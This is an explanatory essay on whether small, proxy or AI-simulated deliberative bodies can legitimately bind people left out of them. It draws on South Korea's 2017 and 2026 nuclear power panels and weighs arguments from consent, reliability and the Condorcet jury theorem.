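# Delegated deliberation: how a small, proxy or simulated body could have authority over people it leaves out

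## What delegated deliberation is

In delegated deliberation, a body reasons toward a decision on behalf of people who do not take part. In its best-known form, a public authority draws a few dozen or a few hundred ordinary people by lot, gives them time and evidence, and treats their conclusion as a guide for the whole population. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, counted 733 such assemblies held between 1979 and 2023. Newer versions replace some or all of the people with AI agents, or with imagined people whose verdict someone else has to work out.

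Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 on a platform that included phasing out nuclear power. Two reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6, were under construction near the city of Ulsan. According to Power Magazine's *Saeul 3's Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation* (2026), the project was 28.8% complete and had already cost about 1.6 trillion won, or roughly $1.4 billion. Work stopped that summer. Instead of cancelling the reactors, the government set up a commission to put the question to 471 randomly selected citizens, who heard both sides. On 20 October the commission announced that 59.5% were for finishing the reactors and 40.5% were against (Jung 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

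Moon accepted this, though it went against his own pledge. In a statement carried in World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, he thanked the participants for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people" and asked the voters who had supported his pledge to accept the outcome too.

That request is harder to justify than it looks. The panel contained fewer than one in 100,000 South Koreans, and nobody had elected any of them. The president's order explains why the builders went back to work, but not why people who never met the 471 or heard their discussions, especially committed opponents of nuclear power, should regard the matter as settled.

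### Four kinds of body

The Korean panel was a mini-public, which is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public, typically of 50 to 200 members, that meets over several sessions and writes joint recommendations. In a deliberative poll, another kind of mini-public, the organisers survey the members before and after discussion, and the members write no joint text. The Korean panel was closer to a deliberative poll, since Nuclear Engineering International reported that the commission based its recommendation on four rounds of surveys.

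Mini-publics are the most familiar of four kinds of body that can deliberate for others. In order of their distance from the people they act for, they are:

- **Human mini-publics.** The members are real people from the population that will be subject to the decision. They weigh the evidence themselves, and afterwards they go home to the same laws and electricity bills as their neighbours.
- **AI delegates.** Each delegate is an AI agent that takes part in a deliberation for one identifiable person. That person is absent but, if the system allows it, can read what the agent contributed and correct or withdraw it.
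- **Simulated assemblies.** A language model plays a set of personas who deliberate among themselves, and no human takes part. The personas may match a population on traits such as age and region, but none of them stands for any actual person.
- **Hypothetical deliberators.** These are people whom someone imagines or models as reasoning under good conditions, and who never meet. Some proposals would set an AI system's goal as whatever such a process of reflection would conclude, an approach called indirect normativity.

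*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) builds a simulated assembly out of Korean personas. First, 640 personas, balanced jointly on sex, age, education and region, answer eight policy questions, each with two possible positions, from two national surveys. Six personas then debate for three rounds. In every round, each agent reads the full transcript so far and speaks once.

On paper this panel is larger than the real one of 2017, and the balancing gives it some claim to resemble the country. Experiments would have to test whether the personas also answer as Koreans would. Even if they did, only data would connect the 640 personas to real people, whereas the 471 members of the real panel were South Koreans themselves, and an AI delegate represents a particular person who can complain. Hypothetical deliberators have a still weaker connection, which rests on an argument about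 what people would conclude if they thought long and well enough.

### Three gaps

Objections to such bodies often mix together three different gaps between those who deliberate and those who have to accept the result.

The participation gap is that most people did not take part in the deliberation. A member of the Korean panel who changed sides could say which argument had persuaded them. People outside the panel received a percentage and perhaps a news report, and could not question the experts or raise a point the panel had missed.

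The body also disbands, and nobody can hold it accountable by voting it out. If the reactors turn out to be a mistake, South Koreans can punish a president or a party, but they cannot remove the 471 people whose votes settled the question, because those people have already gone home.

Finally, the members may not live under the outcome, or may not exist at all. In the Korean case this exposure gap was partial. Everyone on the panel used the national grid, but they came from across the country and the reactors are in one corner of it. One of the reactors, Shin Kori 5 (since renamed Saeul 3), reached its first chain reaction in April 2026 and has a design life of 60 years, Power Magazine reported, so a panel member who was 50 in 2017 will probably not live through half of that time. Many of the people who will live beside the plant in its last decades had not been born when the panel voted.

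A body can have one of these gaps without another. A parliament leaves nearly everyone out of the room, but voters can dismiss it. A dozen residents drawn by lot to settle the parking rules on their own street will live with the rules they choose, but voters can't remove them. An AI delegate bears none of the financial or physical effects of its decisions, so the exposure gap between it and its user is total, but the user may be able to switch it off at any moment.

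| Body | Are the people governed in the room? | Can they remove it? | Do those who deliberate live with the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mini-public | A tiny fraction of them | No | Usually, though not equally or for its whole duration |
| AI delegates | Only through an agent each | Each user can withdraw one agent, if the system allows it | The users do, the agents do not |
| Simulated assembly | No | No, only its operator can change it | No |
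| Hypothetical deliberators | No | No, there is nobody to remove | No |

A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Doubling the Korean panel to 942 members would have left almost as many people outside and made none of the members easier to dismiss. Making members stand for re-election would have closed the accountability gap, but it would also have turned the panel into a small parliament, with the same incentives. AI delegates could in principle give every citizen some presence in a deliberation, which no lottery can do, but the delegates doing the deliberating would have no stake in the result.

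### Authority and two kinds of legitimacy

A body has authority over people when its conclusion settles what they are to do, whether or not its arguments persuade them. Expertise alone does not confer this authority. A reactor engineer may know more about Shin Kori than all 471 panel members together, and we might be foolish to ignore her, but her knowledge does not by itself entitle her to decide whether the country builds the plant. Authority also differs from force, which can make people comply without giving them a reason to think they are obliged to.

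Officials can formally grant a body authority, but that doesn't settle whether they were right to do so. A body has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide for others. Philosophers disagree about whether that right comes from fair procedure, good judgement, consent or something else. A body has perceived legitimacy if the people affected regard its decisions as rightful, which researchers measure with surveys. Surveys can't establish normative legitimacy, which requires an argument.

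South Korea now offers an example of how the two can separate. In September 2026, according to World Nuclear Association's *South Korea* (2026), the energy ministry began a new three-month public deliberation on the role of nuclear power in the national electricity plan for 2026 to 2040. Its citizens' panel is due to meet from 11 to 13 December. The process has official backing, but according to *찬반 갈등에 흔들리는 원전 공론화…시민 숙의에 던져진 과제는?*, by the Hankyoreh reporter 옥 (2026), environmental groups refused to nominate experts because they saw it as a way to justify expansion. The experts who favour expansion then withdrew, demanding that the discussion cover the period to 2050. A public debate planned for 25 November became a briefing at which neutral experts summarised both positions, in front of many empty seats and about 100 online viewers. The panel members began to receive their 208-page briefing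 book only about two weeks before their meeting.

Suppose the members read the book carefully, question the experts who remain and reach a considered view. Their claim to be heard might be quite good, but the public could still reject it because both camps had walked out. Or suppose the members skim the book and vote on first impressions, and the public approves because it hears only that citizens have deliberated. Perceived legitimacy would be high, but it would rest on a false picture. The boycotts are evidence about organised groups, and only a survey could show what the wider public thinks.

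The commission replies that the absent experts were there to present one side's arguments to the panel and never ran the process. This is a fair answer to the charge that the commission can no longer function, but a weaker one to the worry about what the members will hear. A neutral summary of a position may be less forceful than its advocates' own case, and the summariser may not be able to answer follow-up questions.

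### Advising, deciding and ratifying

How much justification a body needs depends on what its conclusion does. An advisory body gives its view to someone who is free to ignore it. The 2026 panel is advisory. 서울신문's *'원전 건설' 시민 인식 변화 듣는다...제12차 전기본 공론화위 출범* (2026) reports that the ministry will consult the panel's result in drawing up the plan. A deciding body's result takes effect without anyone else's approval, as in the citizen courts of ancient Athens. In an intermediate arrangement, a body's decision takes effect only if electors or a legislature later ratify it by vote. British Columbia used this arrangement for its 2004 citizens' assembly on electoral reform. The assembly proposed a new voting system, but the proposal fell short of the 60% support it needed in a referendum.

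Advice is the easiest of these to defend, because an official whom voters can remove still makes the choice. That defence weakens if the official adopts whatever the panel says. The 2017 result was formally only a recommendation, but the panel in effect made the decision, because a presidential spokesperson promised to respect the result on the day it came out and construction resumed within weeks.

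It did so on only one question. World Nuclear News reported in *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* that 53.2% of the members also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, while 35.5% preferred the existing level and 9.7% wanted more. Moon's government pledged to approve no new reactors. But according to the World Nuclear Association, the electricity plan that a later government completed in February 2025 raises the nuclear share to 35.6% by 2038 and includes two more large reactors. Construction at Shin Kori went ahead as the panel recommended, but governments were free to drop its broader preference, and by the time one did, the panel no longer existed to object.

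The wording of the question also affects how much is delegated. In 2017 the central question was whether to finish the reactors. *원전 비중 ‘몇 %가 적정?’… 상·하한 범위 시민이 정한다* (김, Segye Ilbo, 2026) reports that the 2026 commission plans to ask for an upper and a lower limit on nuclear power's share of electricity generation. If the ministry treats those limits as binding, the panel will have set the range and officials will choose the share within it. If the limits are only advisory, the ministry can choose any share and still say that it listened to the panel.

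### The trial jury as precedent

The jury is a familiar body of this sort. A court draws potential jurors at random, and the judge and lawyers may remove some of them. The rest hear the evidence, talk in private and deliver a verdict that the state enforces, with prison if necessary, and then the jury dissolves. In the common-law tradition, jurors do not usually have to explain their verdict. All three gaps are present: almost everyone was left out of the deliberation, nobody can vote the jurors out, and the jurors will not serve the sentence. So unless we are willing to give up juries, we cannot treat these gaps alone as proof that a small temporary body has no right to bind others.

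The Korean panel, which English-language reports called a citizens' jury, resembled a jury only in part. A jury applies law made by others to a single case. In a theft trial, the legislature has already defined theft, the judge explains the definition, and the jurors mainly decide whether the defendant did it. If the judge explains the law wrongly, a higher court can overturn a conviction. Much of a jury's authority therefore comes from institutions that voters can change. The 471 Koreans had no statute setting out how to weigh the risk of an accident against the price of electricity, or the money already spent against the wishes of people living near the plant. They had to choose the standard themselves before applying it, and their decision would affect the whole country for decades.

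The person a verdict will hurt most is also in the courtroom, with a lawyer to challenge the evidence. The residents of Ulsan had no comparable right to appear before the reactor panel and challenge the evidence. The voting rules differ too. In an English criminal court, at least ten members of a jury of twelve must agree on a verdict, while the panel's split of 59.5% to 40.5% corresponds to about seven against five.

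Juries and mini-publics also treat self-interest in opposite ways. Courts exclude jurors who stand to gain or lose by the verdict, whereas a mini-public is meant to resemble the population, including people with a great deal at stake. Having no stake can make a juror seem impartial, but someone voting on a power station without one can seem to be deciding for neighbours whose risks she does not share. The jury is therefore only a limited precedent for the bodies furthest from the people governed. AI personas have no personal stake in a case, which a court would want in a juror, but they have also never lived under any policy they endorse.

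## Grounds on which a small body could bind everyone

Unlike a jury, a citizens' assembly or a panel of AI personas has no statute to apply, so more of its authority has to come from elsewhere. Philosophers have suggested several sources: people authorised the body, they would have agreed with it, they would have been wrong to refuse it, or its procedure is fair and reliable enough to deserve obedience.

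### Actual authorisation

The most familiar argument is based on permission. A people with the right to settle a question, or a government they elected, can hand it to a body and agree in advance to accept its answer. If the body stays within the terms it was given, its answer binds the people much as an arbitrator's ruling binds two firms that agreed to arbitration.

In South Korea this permission passed from the voters to Moon's government, then to the commission and its panel. The first step is the weak point, because people who voted for or against Moon were not voting on whether a panel chosen by lot should decide.

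If authority required each person's own consent, a small body could bind almost nobody. David Enoch notes in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that most people supposedly under a state's authority have not consented to anything relevant. Some theorists look for consent in ordinary behaviour, such as staying in the country, but David Estlund (2009) replies in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that nobody can consent unintentionally. If individual consent were required, a parliament would also lack authority over most citizens, which is more than most opponents of citizens' assemblies want to prove.

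Defenders can lower the standard and say that an institution with authority may lend some of it to a small body. A government can't lend more authority than it has, so the Korean panel could not make binding decisions for people in Japan, even if a serious accident might affect them. The government can also withdraw the authority it lent. A referendum like the one that followed British Columbia's assembly adds the consent only of those who vote yes. If the result binds those who vote no, it does so for whatever reason any vote binds the losing side.

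Borrowed authority also does little to justify choosing one body over another. A government with the power to finish or cancel two reactors could hand the question to 471 citizens, 640 personas or a coin toss, and if its permission were all that mattered, all three answers would bind equally. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) connect authorisation with continuing control over those who act on our behalf, and argue that the losers need a reason to accept defeat. Anyone can follow a vote count, but nobody can inspect how a language model merges many opinions into one statement. A legal mandate would make a simulated assembly's conclusion official without giving the losers a reason to accept it.

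AI delegates have a stronger claim to authority, at least over their own users. Someone who appoints a delegate, knows what it may agree to and can withdraw it has given real permission. But appointing a delegate to argue one's case doesn't imply agreeing to be outvoted, so the user also has to accept the voting rule. People who appointed no delegate have agreed to neither the representation nor the rule. Hypothetical deliberators can't receive a mandate, so in practice it would go to whoever works out their verdict.

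### Hypothetical consent

A small body might have authority over people who never agreed to it if they would have agreed. The best-known version of this idea is John Rawls's original position, an imagined meeting that chooses the basic principles of a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it as a general agreement among representatives of all adult members of the society, whereas earlier philosophers had imagined the judgement of one impartial person. The parties do not know their own talents, tastes or convictions, so they cannot tailor the principles to suit themselves. Rawls argued that they would choose the widest political liberty compatible with the same liberty for everyone, and would allow inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off.

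James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, makes the more practical claim that if a random sample of real people get good information and time to discuss it, their opinions afterwards show what the whole public would think under the same conditions. Nobody can convene the original position, but researchers can test at least parts of Fishkin's claim.

In *The Original Position*, Dworkin accepted for the sake of argument that Rawls's parties would choose as Rawls predicted, and asked why that should matter to anyone else. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, "is no contract at all". Suppose some poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One proposes throwing the hand in, and another, who is about to win, refuses. He might well have agreed if someone had raised the proposal before the game. But he didn't agree, and pointing out that he would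 have is only a way of saying that the proposal is obviously fair. If he can answer the case for its fairness, the hypothetical agreement gives him no further reason to accept it.

Imagined consent can even support the wrong conclusion. A man who did not know that his painting was valuable would have sold it for $100 on Monday. If he learns its value on Tuesday, a court should not make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

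A mini-public escapes part of this criticism. The owner's imagined consent came from ignorance, whereas Fishkin's imagined public knows more than the real one, so a resident of Ulsan cannot complain that the panel attributes a badly informed opinion to her. She can still reply that a forecast of her opinion is not her agreement. The forecast might also go against the panel's conclusion, since about four in ten members still opposed construction at the end, and if the panel mirrored an informed public, a similar share of informed South Koreans would have opposed it too. Rawls's parties can all agree because their ignorance removes the differences between them, but the members of a mini-public still differ, and its conclusion is the view of a majority. Its defenders would have to argue that the minority would have consented to the procedure, which is a separate question from whether to finish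 two reactors.

Dworkin allows that imagined consent sometimes counts. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion. His likely agreement helps to justify the transfusion, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns it, because it reflects what this particular man wanted at the time. Similar reasoning could support an AI delegate that acts for a user it cannot reach, provided it has good evidence of the user's wishes. This reasoning does not support a simulated assembly whose personas correspond to no particular people.

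Rawls's own answer, which Dworkin quotes, is that the conditions built into the original position are ones we already accept, or that philosophical reflection might persuade us to accept. On this view, the imagined meeting is a way of displaying reasons. A rich man who likes a tax rule only because he is rich will find it hard to defend if he must argue as though he did not know his income.

A mini-public can display reasons too, by showing which arguments hold up when ordinary people hear both sides. But its conclusion then gets its force from those arguments, so outsiders have to be able to see them. A citizens' assembly that publishes its reasoning makes this easier than a deliberative poll that publishes only percentages. A simulated assembly might do equally well, since the soundness of an argument about reactor safety doesn't depend on whether a language model produced it. Readers would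 then have reason to consider the simulated assembly's arguments, as they would those in a good pamphlet, but it would have no authority to settle the question for readers who remain unconvinced. The same is true of indirect normativity, unless its supporters can explain why an imagined verdict should bind anyone.

### Normative consent

Perhaps authority depends on what people ought to have agreed to. Estlund (2005) calls this normative consent in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*. Most of us accept that consent is sometimes void, for example when someone gives it under threat. Estlund argues that a refusal can be void too. It is sometimes wrong to refuse another person's authority, and someone who refuses anyway has the same duty to obey as if they had agreed.

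Estlund's main example is a plane crash. A flight attendant who is trying to help the injured orders a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and Joe refuses. If authority required consent, Joe's despicable refusal would free him from hers, which Estlund finds implausible. Joe's duty can also hold when she is mistaken. Suppose she sends him for bandages when he correctly thinks that fresh water should come first. Unless the stakes are especially high, he should still fetch the bandages, because she is in charge.

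One objection is that nobody asks most citizens to consent, so they have not refused, wrongly or otherwise. Estlund replies that asking would make no difference. A person whose refusal would be void has to obey whether she consents or refuses, and it is hard to see why she should be exempt merely because nobody asked her.

An objection that is harder to answer is that consent no longer helps explain the authority. Whatever makes Joe's refusal wrong, such as the needs of the injured and the attendant's training, may be enough to give her authority directly. Estlund answers that these facts establish a duty to accept her authority, and that this duty establishes the authority. The dispute has limited importance for mini-publics, because on either view someone has to show that refusing to accept their authority would be wrong.

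That would have been difficult in the reactor case. Joe faced an emergency, and someone trained for it was already taking charge. South Korea had an elected parliament and a president, and a citizen who wanted them to decide, or wanted a referendum, would not have been behaving like Joe.

Estlund also accepts that some refusals are binding even when they are wrong. Someone who has often borrowed a friend's car may be wrong to refuse to lend her own, but the friend still has no right to take it. But a flatmate who never lets anyone play music eventually loses his veto. Estlund admits that he has no criterion for telling such cases apart. He tentatively suggests that authority differs from the car case because it only creates a duty to obey, and does not permit anyone to interfere with a person or her property. A decision to finish a reactor, however, also puts the neighbours at some risk,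 whether or not they obey. So even a successful argument from normative consent might leave part of that decision unjustified.

The dissertation *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* rejects the theory altogether and argues that, even if it worked, it would bind people to procedures that decide well rather than to democratic ones. The worry is fair, since Joe should obey the attendant partly because the attendant is likely to lead well, and a committee of engineers might also lead well.

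### Fair and reliable procedure

Fairness alone does not seem to get around this. A civic lottery can give people a fair chance of a seat, and each member then has one vote, but a coin toss is also fair, as Estlund points out, and much cheaper. If South Korea had tossed a coin over the reactors instead of convening a commission, few people would have accepted the result, presumably because they want a decision to draw on judgement, and expect human judgement to be at least somewhat better than chance.

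Estlund's alternative is epistemic proceduralism, which he had already sketched in *Who's Afraid of Deliberative Democracy?* (1993). "Epistemic" here means concerned with getting the right answer. Put as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. A procedure tends to reach correct decisions more often than chance would.
2. People with any reasonable point of view can accept that it does.
3. No other procedure that they could all accept does better.
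4. Its decisions therefore bind people, within limits, even when they are wrong.

His model is the jury trial. A jailer who believes a convicted prisoner is innocent must not unlock the cell, and neighbours who think an acquitted man is guilty must not punish him themselves. They must respect the verdict partly because testimony, cross-examination and discussion give trials some tendency to get things right. It would be hard to say why anyone should respect verdicts reached at random.

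This suits mini-publics better than the arguments from consent do, because a body can keep its authority even when it is wrong or fails to persuade a minority. But it requires evidence that the body is reliable. In his *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), Estlund concedes that he has not offered much defence of the claim that democracies tend to decide well. If that claim still needs defending for whole democracies, we can't assume it holds for a panel that meets for one question and then disbands.

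### The Condorcet jury theorem

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 seems to supply what is missing. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that *n* people vote, where *n* is odd. Each votes sincerely and has the same probability *p* of being right, and one person's being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

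P = Σ C(n, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here *h* is the number of people who vote correctly, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick *h* people out of *n*. With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or about 16.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 40.8%. So the majority is right 57.5% of the time, a little more often than any one voter.

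With 101 such voters, the sum runs from 51 correct votes to 101. On average about 55.6 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority goes wrong only when the number of correct votes falls roughly one standard deviation or more below the average, which happens about 16% of the time. The other 84% of the time, the majority is right. Goodin and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic aspects of representative government*, calculate the majority's reliability for several sizes of group:

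| Voters | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 55% | Each right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 52.7% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| 101 | 58.0% | 84.4% | 97.9% |
| 1,001 | 73.7% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The result depends heavily on individual competence. Estlund writes that a majority of 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time is almost certain to be right, but the figure in the table for 1,001 people is 73.7%. If each person is right less than half the time, larger groups are more likely to be wrong. When each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Estlund thinks competence could easily fall below 50%, since people with systematic prejudices about race or sex may do worse than chance on questions that involve race or sex.

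Independence matters just as much. Suppose that 100 of the 101 voters copy the remaining one. The vote is unanimous, but it reflects only one person's judgement and is right 55% of the time. Even occasional copying can make a large group little more reliable than one person. Suppose that each voter sometimes copies a leader, who is also right 55% of the time, and otherwise judges alone. When the leader is wrong, a voter gets the answer right only if she ignores him and judges correctly. If she copies him one time in eleven, her chance of doing both is 10/11 × 0.55, or exactly one half. If voters copy him more often than that, the majority in a large enough group will almost always be wrong when he is, so it will be right only about 55% of the time.

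The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who rely on the same evidence can make the same mistakes, even when a secret ballot stops their votes from influencing one another. For example, a panel's briefing book might be sound on four-fifths of the questions and misleading on the rest. If each member has a 65% chance of being right on the sound questions and a 15% chance on the misleading ones, members average 55%. A panel of 101 would be nearly always right on the first group and nearly always wrong on the second, so it would be right about 80% of the time overall, and adding members could not raise it above 80%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the theorem with more defensible premises. They conclude that large groups are fallible but do better than small ones.

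If larger groups are more likely to be right, that is a reason to ask everybody rather than a mini-public. By Condorcet's formula, 471 independent members who were each right 55% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98.5% of the time, but millions of equally competent voters would almost never be wrong. Goodin and Spiekermann calculate how competent the members of a small body would have to be to match an electorate of 131 million, about the turnout in the 2008 US presidential election. If each voter were right 51% of the time, each of 539 electors would have to be right 97.6% of the time.

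Deliberation could close most of that gap. If it made the small body's collective judgement one percentage point more reliable, electors who were right 55.1% of the time would be good enough. The required competence falls so far because the last percentage point before certainty is by far the hardest to gain. Goodin and Spiekermann assume this improvement and do not measure it. Discussion could produce it by turning up new evidence, defining the options better or exposing a bad premise, though it could also spread one person's error to the whole group. The case for a small panel has to rest on what its members do together, because having so few members makes its collective judgement less reliable.

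The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. The question of what a reactor will cost has one, but it is less clear that there is a correct answer to how much extra accident risk cheaper electricity is worth. The theorem does not show that the two options on the ballot were the best available, either.

Independence is a particular problem for simulated assemblies, because personas that all run on one language model may share its errors. If they do, 640 personas provide far fewer than 640 independent judgments. Lazar and Manuali doubt that AI agents would think as diversely as the people they stand in for, though they raise this as a question, not a measured result.

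### Why reliability is not a right to rule

Even if a body overcame all these problems and was right 99% of the time, Estlund argues that this alone would not entitle it to govern. He calls the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know far better than her patient what to do, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

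An argument from knowledge to authority needs a further premise, such as that those who know best should rule. Estlund tests this premise on religion. If one faith were true and had consequences for politics, the premise would imply that its followers should govern everyone else, including people who have no idea that it is true. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he makes the same point about giving economists or college graduates more say. They may know better, but he argues that the justification fails if some reasonable citizens could doubt that they do.

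In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replies that "because I know best", if true, is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test of general acceptability makes his defence of democracy nearly circular. Caplan is right that numbers alone explain little. Estlund's case does rest on the test, which disregards objections from the crazy and the vicious but leaves open exactly whose objections count. Estlund grants in his 2011 reply that he has said little in favour of the test beyond answering objections to it.

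Other philosophers separate knowledge from authority without relying on that test. Fabienne Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, discusses Stephen Darwall's view that an expert's claim rests on reasons that hold no matter who states them, while authority depends on a relationship in which one person may make demands of another. Cristina Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, argues that if correct answers were the only aim, democracy would have no justification once an elite proved better at finding them.

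Mini-publics are more vulnerable to this objection than they appear. The better deliberation works, the more the members learn that their neighbours don't know, and the closer the panel comes to being a small group of experts. But the members are chosen by lottery, and people who would never agree on which experts to trust may still accept a random draw. A simulated assembly lacks this advantage. If tests showed that it matched the conclusions of human panels nineteen times out of twenty, that would be a good reason to consult it, but on Estlund's view it would have authority only if reasonable people who distrust language models could also accept it.

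The table sets out what each argument would require of each kind of body.

| Ground | Human mini-public | AI delegates | Simulated assembly | Hypothetical deliberators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual authorisation | A mandate from an institution with authority over those affected | Users who appoint them and accept the voting rule, plus a separate mandate over everyone else | A mandate, and a way for the losers to check the result | A mandate for whoever works out the verdict |
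| Hypothetical consent | Evidence that an informed public would agree, and published reasons | Good evidence of each user's own wishes | Evidence about real people, and arguments that stand without the personas | A defence of the imagined conditions and of the verdict drawn from them |
| Normative consent | A reason why it is wrong to prefer a parliament or a referendum | A reason why it is wrong to insist on speaking for oneself | A reason why it is wrong to insist on human deciders | A reason why it is wrong to insist on asking living people |
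| Fair and reliable procedure | Better-than-chance judgement, errors that are not all shared, and a method that reasonable people can accept | The same, from delegates that follow their users faithfully | The same, despite personas that may all run on one model | A way of finding the verdict that is reliable and that others can check |

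## Whether outsiders should defer, and whether they do

A resident of Ulsan who opposed the Shin Kori reactors in 2017 learned little except that most members of a panel of strangers wanted to finish building them. Philosophers disagree about whether news like this gives her a reason to change her mind, or at least to accept the reactors. Political scientists have run experiments on how people respond to it.

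### Lafont's argument against binding assemblies

The fullest case against letting mini-publics make binding decisions comes from the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* She starts from the idea that a people governs itself only if citizens can see the laws they must obey as reasonable, so that they comply willingly and not just because the state would make them. The argument then goes roughly like this:

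1. Citizens should be able to endorse, on reflection, the laws they have to obey.
2. A random sample resembles the public when it first meets, so its opinions at that point are roughly the public's.
3. The members then learn and argue for days, and many change their minds. Almost nobody else goes through this.
4. The resemblance at the start therefore doesn't show that the public would accept the conclusion at the end.
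5. Outsiders cannot vote the members out if they dislike the result.
6. A law that binds outsiders merely because the panel chose it therefore asks them to defer blindly.

Mini-publics attract democrats because they seem to combine what Lafont calls a filter and a mirror. Deliberation filters out ignorance and manipulation, and random selection makes the panel mirror the public. Lafont objects that the filtering makes the panel a worse mirror. An ordinary poll would do just as well if deliberation never changed the members' opinions, but if it does change them, the panel may end up with opinions that the public does not hold, and presenting those as the voice of the people is misleading.

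A defender could drop the claim that the panel mirrors the public and say only that it judges well. She replies that it would be a remarkable coincidence if a cross-section of citizens always made the best judges. Organisers might do better to add some well-informed foreigners, or to exclude citizens likely to be biased, as courts do with jurors. And if the public's uninformed opinion deserves so little weight, it is hard to see why the public should elect governments.

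A defender could instead argue that outsiders should trust the members because they are people like them. Members drawn by lot have no seat to defend and probably no hidden agenda, but they may not share an outsider's values. Someone who trusts the charity Oxfam on poverty cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite, and a good random sample will include people who side with each. The Korean panel remained divided to the end, so an outsider could not learn from its headline result which side she would have joined. She could find out by studying the panel's materials, but then she would be relying on her own judgement and would no longer need to trust the panel.

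Lafont also thinks that such shortcuts work badly in practice. The philosopher Philip Pettit had proposed that a commission representing both experts and the general public should oversee criminal sentencing, because politicians can exploit one horrific crime to win support for harsher punishments. She answers that no amount of manipulation would bring back the death penalty in Europe, where most citizens have firmly rejected it, whereas in the United States the question is still open. Convincing citizens takes longer than convincing a panel, but she thinks a policy is safe from a backlash only once citizens support it. However, France abolished the death penalty in 1981, when polls showed that most French people wanted to keep it, and opinion shifted only later. Still, an elected parliament made that decision in public, and voters could have punished it.

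She would keep mini-publics and use them, among other things, to help minorities challenge a settled majority. Environmental groups in South Korea, for example, could point out that most of the 2017 panel, after hearing both sides, wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Other South Koreans would then have a reason to reconsider the question, though they would have no duty to agree.

### What makes deference blind

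Much depends on the word "blind", which critics have read in different ways. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, therefore distinguishes three meanings:

| Kind of blindness | What the person who defers lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Any reason to expect the decision she would make herself if she had the relevant information | A voter picks a candidate by tossing a coin |
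| Reflective | Any reason at all for deferring to this person or body | Someone obeys a stranger without asking why |
| Informational | Knowledge of the issue | Someone follows Oxfam's advice on a bill she has not read |

Someone who follows Oxfam knows little about the bill but has reason to think that Oxfam shares her aims, so her deference is not politically blind. By contrast, a voter convinced by Estlund that majorities tend to be right has a reason to follow the majority, but a correct decision might still go against her values.

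Lafont objects only to politically blind deference. She thinks free consent does not make it acceptable, because citizens who let a dictator make every decision do not live in a democracy, even if they can withdraw their permission later.

The same distinction applies to bodies made up of AI agents. A user may have good reason to expect that her own AI delegate will argue as she would, so relying on it need not be politically blind even if she knows nothing about the issue. That reason doesn't extend to accepting whatever a majority of delegates decides, because most of them act for other people. In a simulated assembly, an outsider can't tell whether the majority shares her values just from knowing that the personas match the census. Lafont also asked "whether the counterfactual or the actual people should rule", and hypothetical deliberators are counterfactual by definition.

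### Choosing when to defer

In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Goodin (2020) attacks the last step of the argument. He argues that deference is not blind when people use their own judgement to decide when to defer, to whom and how far. His example is a passenger on a sinking ship, who obeys the captain partly because she judges that an orderly evacuation needs someone in charge.

Goodin's main political example is a deliberative poll held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many members arrived opposed to letting a two-thirds majority of parliament elect the president, which they saw as a politicians' scheme. They came to support it because only the parties could mount a national campaign, so a popular vote was more likely to produce a party politician. Goodin argues that a television viewer who heard about this could reasonably change her mind too.

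The example is persuasive partly because the viewer can learn the members' reason as well as their conclusion. She can consider whether only parties could run such a campaign, which she could not do if she saw only a percentage. Goodin adds that his argument does not entitle anyone to demand deference from people it fails to persuade. So even if he is right, he has shown only that outsiders may choose to follow a panel, not that a government may use the panel's conclusion to bind those who refuse.

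Lafont replies that choosing to defer does not make a decision one's own. Suppose a majority approves gene editing of human embryos, and someone accepts this because majorities are usually right. She still does not know whether gene editing is acceptable because it is harmless or because its benefits outweigh the risks to some people. These reasons have different implications for other policies, so she can obey the decision but cannot fit it together with the rest of her beliefs.

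But Lafont concedes a point that may weaken her argument more than she admits. Goodin imagines a voter who accepts a mathematical result showing that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person the decision she wants more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this voter does not defer blindly, because the voter has a reason to expect decisions she would like. Yet Lafont also maintains that outsiders have no more reason to think a mini-public's majority shares their values than to think its minority does.

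These two claims are hard to reconcile. If the Korean panel was a fair sample, a South Korean with no idea which way she would have leaned had about a 60% chance of ending up with the majority. If 95% of the panel had agreed, she could have been fairly confident that she would have too. But most people know something about themselves. A lifelong opponent of nuclear power has good reason to think she would have been in the minority, so the sample gives her little or no reason to defer.

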